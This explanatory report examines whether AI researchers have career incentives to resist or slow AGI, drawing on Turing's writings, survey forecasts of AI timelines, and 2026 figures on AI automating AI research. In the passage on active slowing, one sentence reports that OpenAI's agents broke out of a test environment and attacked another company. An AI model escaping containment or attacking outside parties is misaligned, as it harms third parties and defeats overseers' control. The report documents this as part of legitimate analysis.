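# Whether AI researchers have incentives to resist or slow AGI, and what is known of their attitudes

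## What it would mean for AI researchers to resist AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It could take over the work of AI researchers, meaning people who publish or hold jobs in research on AI methods, so at least some of them have a personal reason to want it late or never. That reason does not necessarily influence what they say or do. The British mathematician Alan Turing voiced versions of the suspicion that it might four times between 1947 and 1951, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

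Turing's last and plainest statement on the subject was *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for the BBC radio program *The '51 Society*. He asked listeners to assume that machines able to learn from experience were possible and to consider the consequences of building them. He expected religious opposition, of the kind Galileo met, and further opposition from "the intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job". He thought these intellectuals would probably be mistaken, because people would have plenty to do in keeping their own intelligence up to the standard of the machines. But in the same passage he predicted that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. His reassurance addressed only employment, so it would not have calmed an intellectual who feared losing rank or the pleasure of finding things out.

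Turing's 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society is closer to the case of AI researchers. It was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In the text printed in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing divides the people around the machine into "masters", who plan its programs, and "servants", who feed it cards and repair it. He expected the machine to replace both. It could replace the masters because once any technique becomes routine, someone can write a program to carry it out. But Turing saw "a very real danger" that the masters would refuse to write such programs, make a mystery of everything they did, and answer any threatening proposal with excuses in "well chosen gibberish".

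Unlike most threatened workers, Turing's masters, the programmers, can withhold knowledge needed to replace them. A telephone operator could not delay the automatic exchange by keeping quiet about how to connect a call. In the same lecture, Turing also gave the programmers a reason to welcome the machine. He thought it would need a great many able mathematicians to prepare its problems, so demand for the masters would rise before it fell.

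Turing's remarks of 1948 and 1950 are about denying that machines can be intelligent. In a 1948 report for the laboratory, he listed reasons why people assume that they cannot be, beginning with an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals. This occurs, he wrote, "as much amongst intellectual people as amongst others: they have more to lose." He thought intellectuals had more at stake, but he did not say that they deny the possibility more often than other people. He went a little further in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he wrote that the wish to believe in human superiority "is likely to be quite strong in intellectual people", because they value thinking more highly and base their claim to superiority on it. This remark is still about how strong the wish is, not how often intellectuals deny that machines can be intelligent.

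Turing had no data for any of this, but he could draw on what his colleagues said. Three months before the 1947 lecture, his director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, had assured readers of *The Times* that the new machines would in no way replace thought.

### What counts as AGI

"Most intellectual work" is a loose standard, and other definitions of AGI use different criteria. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, traces much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differences in definition. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The review points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological theory to divide human intelligence into ten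 domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests designed for people to measure AI on each. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework adds a scale for how autonomously a system works. In 2021, the writer Holden Karnofsky proposed a related threshold for what he called transformative AI, a process that automates scientific and technological progress.

The choice of definition matters a good deal when the subject is researchers' own interests. Suppose a researcher expects AI to run most of the science at her laboratory within three years, but thinks people will keep doing most other paid work for thirty. She would expect AGI in three years by Karnofsky's threshold and in thirty by the economic test, though her own prospects are the same under both. If a survey asked her about "AGI" without defining it, her answer would depend on which meaning she had in mind.

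Facts about AI don't settle such differences either. In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the model GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence. By 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was suggesting that some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports her remark and notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models.

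Turing had the same problem with the word "think". He called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll on how people use the word, and replaced the question with a test that has an observable outcome, whether a questioner exchanging typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. Surveys of AI researchers need a similar substitution. The largest ones try to make it by describing a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asking when it will exist.

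### Disbelief, withdrawal and active slowing

"Resistance" can mean not believing that AGI is possible or near, declining to work on it, or acting to slow or stop it. People who accuse researchers of resisting AGI need to say which they mean, because evidence for one kind of resistance can be evidence against another.

Turing described this kind of disbelief in 1948. A current example is the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, whom *Pathways to AGI* cites as denying that anyone will ever reach AGI. Calling disbelief resistance is a little unfair, because people who think AGI is impossible don't see themselves as resisting it. Disbelief still belongs on the list because it could protect a researcher's sense of worth, as Turing suspected, and because a field that disbelieves in AGI will put less money and effort into building it.

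The purest example of withdrawal is still Turing's imagined masters, who keep their jobs and withhold what they know. Researchers can also decline to work on AGI in more ordinary ways, such as leaving a company that pursues it or choosing a research topic that does not lead to it. Outsiders cannot easily recognize these choices as resistance, because a researcher who moves from language models to medical imaging may be avoiding AGI or may just be interested in medical imaging.

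Active slowing is easier to observe because it usually happens in public. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of fast AI progress. As Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI follow human intentions and values) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become compulsory, enforced by outside auditors and governments. A public appeal is a milder form of slowing than stopping a training run. OpenAI said that it had paused some training after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

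Pachocki asks for a slower pace because he thinks powerful systems are coming, whereas someone who shares Dettmers's view has little reason to ask for a slowdown over AGI. A survey showing that many researchers doubt AGI would therefore be weak evidence that they want to stop it, and might well be evidence that they don't.

### Having an incentive, being moved by it, acting on it

An incentive here means a personal gain or loss that depends on whether or when AGI arrives. A person can have an incentive without noticing it, and without it shaping what they believe or want. When it does shape belief, psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it suits one's interests or identity and not because the evidence supports it. A person influenced by an incentive may still not act on it.

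Pachocki, for example, has called for slower progress, but nothing in Kahn's account supports the claim that he is protecting his profession. He does have something to lose, at least in principle, because OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system would do a large part of what its human researchers do. But the reasons he gives concern safety. In the same essay he says that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defenses, a point he would have little reason to raise if he were trying to save researchers' jobs. He also works for a company that gains from moving fast, which gives him a substantial incentive to hurry alongside any incentive to delay.

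A researcher who would lose from AGI may still have no motive to resist it, either because she has competing incentives or because she doesn't expect it to arrive soon. If she thinks AGI is a century away, she expects to lose nothing from it during her career, even if it would hurt her badly if it came tomorrow.

A researcher who would much prefer that AGI never came may still have no selfish reason to resign. Suppose that AGI would end her career, and that her resignation would delay it by an afternoon. If she resigned, she would give up her salary today to protect her career for one more afternoon, so she is better off staying. Under a coordinated slowdown, meaning a reduction in pace that binds all developers, she would get a delay of years and might keep her job in the meantime. If fear for their jobs motivates researchers at all, it should therefore lead them to support binding rules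 well before it leads them to resign, so a lack of resignations is weak evidence about what they want.

Inferring researchers' motives from their actions is also unreliable. Two researchers can sign the same open letter, one from fear of catastrophe and the other from fear of losing their job. To tell these motives apart, one would have to compare the views of people who have the same information but different amounts at stake.

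### A motive does not refute a belief

Even if such a comparison showed that some researchers doubt AGI because doubting it suits them, AGI could still be impossible. Judging a belief false because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Turing mostly avoided it, despite his low opinion of his opponents' motives.

Turing's 1950 paper responds to a series of objections to thinking machines. One, which he named the "Heads in the Sand" objection, is that the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing saw no argument there to refute and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. Another, the mathematical objection, rests on results by Kurt Gödel and others, including Turing himself, which show that any given machine of a certain type must fail on some questions. It concludes that human minds surpass machines.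 The people most likely to press this argument were mathematicians and philosophers, the intellectuals whose pride he had just described, but he still answered it on its merits. He wrote that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too.

An expert's motives matter when the reasons for a claim are hard to check and a listener must rely on the expert's word. Suppose that a researcher would call AGI distant nine times in ten if it were distant, and three times in ten if it were near. A listener who began with even odds and hears "distant" should then move to three to one in favor of "distant". Now suppose that career incentives would lead the researcher to say "distant" nine times in ten either way. The answer then gives the listener no information, so the odds should stay even. The motive is a reason to disregard the testimony, but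 it isn't evidence that AGI is near. The same discount applies to a researcher who holds shares in an AI company and says that AGI is close.

### Why the question is now practical

Turing was guessing about machines that did not exist, but by late 2026 AI does a measurable part of AI research. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Claude ran none of the measured work entirely alone. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that AI agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October.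 Kahn notes that people there still set the research priorities. Researchers at these companies can watch their work change from month to month, so they no longer have to imagine very much when asked about their own replacement.

Self-interest would lead researchers to resist AGI only if four conditions hold. They must expect AGI, or at least the automation of their own work, soon enough to affect their careers. They must stand to lose more from it than they gain, counting jobs, pay and prestige. The prospect of that loss must influence what they say they want, and they must act on those wishes. Surveys and interviews provide evidence about researchers' expectations and stated wishes. Contracts and career paths provide evidence about what they stand to gain or lose, and resignations, open letters and refusals provide evidence about how they act.

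## What researchers expect, for AI and for their own jobs

AI researchers have a career reason to resist AGI only if they expect it to arrive during their careers. The longest record of their expectations comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed them four times since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest round with published results took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal two years later. They tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They had about 18,500 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward for about 15 minutes'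 work. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views on AI risk.

The sample leans toward universities. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who did not reply, so the answers are a poor guide to opinion at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The sample does not seem to overrepresent people preoccupied with the subject, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level machines might arrive. Presumably, then, most researchers are not very worried about being replaced.

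The survey software gave each respondent a random selection of questions and, for many topics, picked the wording at random. If two wordings drew very different answers, the wording caused the difference, because random assignment made the two groups of respondents alike.

About 1,700 people gave usable dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 770 others gave dates for full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about feasibility, so a job can count as automatable even if no employer has replaced anyone.

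Each person supplied three points, such as the number of years until they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

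*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar date, 2060, from a separate survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019. The expected date for HLMI therefore hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years closer in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released.

The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. If that person was 30 at the time, the forecast date for HLMI (2047) would interrupt their career at age 54, but the date for full automation of labor (2116) would come long after it, when they would be 123.

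### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

In the 2023 survey, respondents expected full automation of labor about 70 years after HLMI, and the gap was even wider in the earlier rounds. Yet a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every one.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the two questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". The HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full-automation question did not, so respondents could allow for wars or collapses. Before answering it, they also estimated when four particular occupations would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. Respondents who have just thought about the job they consider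 hardest to automate will probably give later dates than those asked only about "every task".

Some respondents may also reject the assumption that automating every task in a job amounts to automating the job. Connacher Murphy, an author of a report on another forecasting survey, called this equivalence "reasonably disputed" in a reply to Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. For example, a list of a surgeon's tasks might leave out taking responsibility for the result.

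Forecasts also depend on whether respondents estimate years or probabilities. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, which implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Among respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 70 for full automation of labor. Adamczewski argues that the two questions are versions of one question and should count equally, which gives a combined 50% date of 2073. Respondents disagreed widely. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance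 to a 60% chance. For full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of answers was near zero and another was near certainty.

This spread is more useful than any average for judging incentives. A quarter of respondents saw a more than 60% chance that machines could take over all tasks or occupations by 2048, which gave them good reason to think about their careers. Another quarter put the chance below 1%, so a general claim that AI researchers feel threatened, or that they feel safe, would be wrong about a large share of them.

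Most people who have read about the survey have probably seen only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Anyone who cites the 2047 HLMI date to argue that researchers must fear for their jobs should also consider the survey's 2116 date for full automation.

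### Dates for the job of AI researcher

The four occupations in the survey were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, so respondents who got these questions had to forecast when their own job could be automated. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) sorted the 2016 answers by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Europe gave a 50% chance that the job of AI researcher could be automated by 2096, compared with 2125 for those from Asia and 2140 for those from North America. Their dates for surgeon ranged only from 2047 to 2062. In 2023, the date for AI researcher still came after those for HLMI and surgeon, and before the one for full automation of labor, so it lies between 2047 and 2116.

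Taken literally, respondents' answers imply that people will still be better at AI research for some time after machines have become better than people at every task. This may reflect the professional vanity that Turing suspected.

Much of the oddity comes from the questions, though. In 2023 respondents also predicted that surgeons would be automated after HLMI, and presumably few of them had a personal reason to protect surgery. They gave a date after HLMI for solving a famous open problem in mathematics too, although that is plainly a task. Giving AI research a later date than HLMI is therefore not evidence that respondents have special feelings about it.

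The format does not explain why respondents expected AI researchers' jobs to be automated so much later than surgeons', because the same people dated both jobs in the same set of questions. In 2016, respondents from North American universities put the automation of surgeons' jobs 41 years away and that of AI researchers' jobs 124 years away. They may have been flattering themselves, or they may have sincerely thought AI research was harder to automate. There is a reasonable argument that it is. As long as there is something machines cannot do, there is work left for whoever improves them, so AI research should be among the last jobs to go. Machines might also become better than people at making those improvements, but researchers could still sincerely believe the argument.

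Respondents expected AI to be able to do part of their work before it could do their whole job. In 2023 they expected it to be able to write a conference-quality machine-learning paper before HLMI, and so before 2047. Most of them were in the sample because they had published papers of that kind.

Researchers also quickly revised their forecasts for their own job. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave a 50% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job came about 22 years closer, while the date for surgeons moved by about 6 years and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. These figures leave out the most extreme answers and cover only respondents who gave their answers in years. Long forecasts have more room to shrink than short ones, but vanity ought to have made researchers slower to revise the forecast for their own job.

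Respondents also skipped the question about AI researchers more often than any other. In the version that asked for years, 90.3% of those who saw it answered, against an average of 96% across the survey. Some may have skipped it because the question made them uncomfortable. Others may just have been tired. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used the year before, AI researcher is the bottom row of a table with three blanks for each occupation, where tired respondents would be most likely to give up. People who think machines will never do the job also have no obvious number to enter. The effect is small, at about two dozen extra skips among the roughly 400 people who saw this version.

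When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "computer and mathematical" work, which includes computer scientists, programmers and mathematicians, with 91 answers. The sciences followed with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. Question order may have influenced these answers too, because the question came just after the table that ends with "AI researcher". Respondents also know the hard parts of their own work better than those of other people's, which would lead them to overrate its difficulty even without any wish to feel superior.

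AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, so its results don't show whether their answers reflect pride or an honest opinion about how hard the work is. Surveying surgeons too would settle much of this. If surgeons expected machines to replace AI researchers first, and AI researchers expected the opposite, both groups would seem to be favoring themselves.

### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

Some of the 2023 forecasts can now be compared with events, and several gave dates that were much too late. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

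Respondents expected that within ten years AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. By late 2026 AI was helping to prove results that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, so the Putnam is no longer a demanding test for AI.

The survey's hardest mathematical item was to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents did not expect even odds of this until after 2047. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished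 work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea, and the result may not meet the survey's wording. If not, the result seems to meet it more than twenty years before respondents expected even odds.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a greater achievement but a worse fit, because it involved human input. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he guided the approach until near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

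Respondents forecast better on a task closer to their daily work. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could take a one-sentence instruction, download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further) to score higher on a chosen benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Reducing these failures is harder than raising one score, although the survey task requires the AI to work from a one-sentence instruction.

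The machine-learning paper is harder to judge. For this item, AI must take a one-sentence research question, conduct the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human help. Respondents expected this to take more than ten years. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing parts of such work unaided. But a conference paper usually takes people months, and people at Anthropic still supervised the research that Claude led.

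Respondents were too cautious about machines doing mathematics and, it seems, too optimistic about machines doing manual jobs. In 2016 they expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027, but in later rounds they gave a later date. Vanity about intellectual work could explain both errors, but so could the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for machines.

### More recent expectations

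AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in an October *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still relied on the 2023 round. Newer forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. The panel consists of experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

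The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts made in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

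The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought only 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. The date is also for a less demanding achievement than HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people.

The panel is not a sample of AI researchers either. The 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. An economist or a think tank researcher may know a lot about AI without having a career in AI research to lose.

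The institute has corrected its account of another question, about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute had wrongly reported as a 23% chance that it would happen.

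Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that events most closely match the rapid scenario. That figure does not show how likely anyone thought rapid progress was. Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, which might have pushed answers upward. Murphy replied that panelists had only to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over votes by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

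The panel has underestimated AI too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasts from late 2025 for a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. Most of the panel's experts are not computer scientists, so they had less professional pride at stake in programming. Since they also underestimated progress, there is less need to explain the AI researchers' late dates by vanity.

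Some people who follow AI forecasting closely expect much earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in an open forecasting survey the year before gave a median date of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task. Their forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right. But people who volunteer for such a survey probably already think progress is fast, and doing well on one year's benchmarks does not show that they are right about 2030.

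The institute's panel also forecast entry-level hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. People with no more than a year of experience made up 15% of new hires there in 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% when the panel answered in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay close to that 7% through 2040, and some panelists gave AI as a reason. The figures cover all staff, not only researchers. If AI does make it harder to start a research career, however, students who have not yet published will lose out first, and surveys of published authors do not include them.

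## The threat to researchers' jobs and professional identity

A researcher does not necessarily lose out when AI takes over some of her tasks. Suppose she spends half her week coding experiments and half deciding which ones to run. If AI agents start writing the code, her programming skill loses value, but her judgment gains value because each good decision leads to more finished experiments. She may well come out ahead, while a colleague who programs brilliantly but has mediocre ideas probably won't. Whether either has a reason to resist further automation depends on which tasks AI does now, which it will do next, and how much research their employer wants to pay for.

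### How much of AI research AI now does

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released figures on this in autumn 2026. The figures seem to conflict, mostly because each lab counted something different.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report from OpenAI, found that agents succeeded at 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers chose to give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that rate had been 23% in March, and the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. These rates exclude tasks that nobody would give to an agent, so they don't mean that agents were doing 46% of the research. Some of the improvement may also come from researchers learning what to delegate.

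AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of inference coding, which is writing the software that runs a finished model. Someone who mostly watches training runs is therefore much more exposed to automation than someone who writes that software.

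Anthropic estimated that in August Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. The index behind this figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI notes. The figure comes closer to measuring how much of the job AI has taken over. But it does not show how much staff time Claude has freed, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with work it does not lead.

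Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview a few weeks later, the lab's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

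AI can do many of a lab's tasks without making the lab faster if the tasks left to people hold up everything else. Progress at Anthropic does seem to have sped up, judging by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

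Researchers still set the direction. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Judgment may not stay a human specialty for long, however. The news site gentic.news describes an Anthropic test in which a model and a human researcher each chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a smaller decision than choosing what to study for three years, but such decisions were expected to become more valuable once agents wrote the code.

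### Why automation can raise or lower demand for researchers

Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work in each unit of research, at no cost. Each unit then takes only 1 − *s* as much labor as before. If labor is the only cost, the price also falls to 1 − *s* of its old level, and buyers want more research at the lower price. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which the amount people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the amount of research grows by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*). Multiplying that by the labor in each unit gives the change in the total labor needed:

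(1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

If *s* = 0.5, AI does half the work, so each unit of research takes half the labor and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want 1.41 times as much research, and the need for researchers falls to 0.71 of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want 2.83 times as much, and the need rises to 1.41 times its old level. With an elasticity of 1, buyers want twice as much, and the need for researchers doesn't change.

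| Share of the work AI does | Researchers needed, *e* = 0.5 | Amount of research, *e* = 1.5 | Researchers needed, *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | any amount | 0 |

The last row matters most to anyone whose job is at stake. If AI does all of the work, any finite amount of research takes no human labor, whatever the elasticity. (The formula can't be used here for elasticities above 1, because it divides by zero.) With an elasticity of 1.5, demand for researchers keeps rising until just before it disappears. A researcher who sees more job offers every year can therefore conclude that AI cannot yet do everything she does, but not that her profession is safe.

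The optimistic column also becomes less plausible in the lower rows. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, which corresponds to the 99% row. For the number of researchers to grow tenfold at that point, demand for research would have to grow a thousandfold, with enough chips and electricity to meet it.

Some of the assumptions are too favorable to researchers. AI is not free, since at list prices the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Research also has costs other than labor, such as computing power for experiments. If computing power is half the cost of research, and AI does half of the labor for free, the price of research falls only to 0.75 of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of researchers needed then falls to 0.77 of its old level instead of rising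 to 1.41, and keeping everyone employed would take an elasticity of about 2.4.

The model also assumes that research can expand as far as buyers want, and that the same people can do whatever work remains. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the related point that even infinitely fast coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. Researchers who do the bottleneck work are in a better bargaining position, but their work is also an obvious target for the next round of automation. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a professor predicts that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means" once humans are the bottleneck.

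There is little evidence on how much more research gets done when it becomes cheaper. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, which means they did about 37 extra hours' worth for every 100 they would have done anyway. This suggests that cheaper research does lead to more of it, but the extra work included nonessential documentation and data dashboards, which a company might not pay many more people to produce. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed are rising. However, most software engineers are not AI researchers, and job statistics lag behind the technology by months.

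OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have frontier agents for three months. The Rundown AI reports that the median answer was 40%. People might answer differently if they expected to be among those given up.

### Skill, status and being needed

Researchers could lose much of what they like about their jobs even if they keep their salaries. The fullest evidence comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them at length. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and on average thought it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

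Their feelings about this varied with what they had enjoyed before. One engineer, who had programmed for 25 years and got much of their professional satisfaction from being good at it, called the change "the end of an era for me". A pay rise would not replace that satisfaction. Another had expected to feel scared or bored by this point, but was excited instead and had lost almost nothing, because they had discovered that they cared about what the code did and not about writing it.

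AI can also reduce how often colleagues turn to researchers for their expertise. Questions that used to go to colleagues now went to Claude first, and one senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came by less often, while admitting that they now got better answers. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together. At OpenAI, several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck. Nobody lost a job, but colleagues no longer needed the team's sessions, and it moved on to improving other systems.

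Many of the Anthropic interviewees worried about the long term. One was optimistic in the short term but thought that AI would eventually "make me and many others irrelevant". Another said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". One interviewee said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to give it to Claude, and another occasionally worked without Claude to stay sharp. This is a very mild kind of holding back, done for pleasure or practice rather than to remain indispensable, which was why Turing's masters kept their techniques to themselves.

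The answers in these interviews were not anonymous, and staff were talking to their employer, Anthropic, about a product it sells, so they had reason to sound cheerful. That makes their regrets more believable than their enthusiasm. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues, and it mostly describes their feelings without reporting how many people shared them. The study also focuses more on coding than on research ideas, and it predates several generations of better models.

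By late 2026, the threat extended to researchers' role in coming up with ideas. OpenAI's interviewees still criticized agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in coming up with ideas would last.

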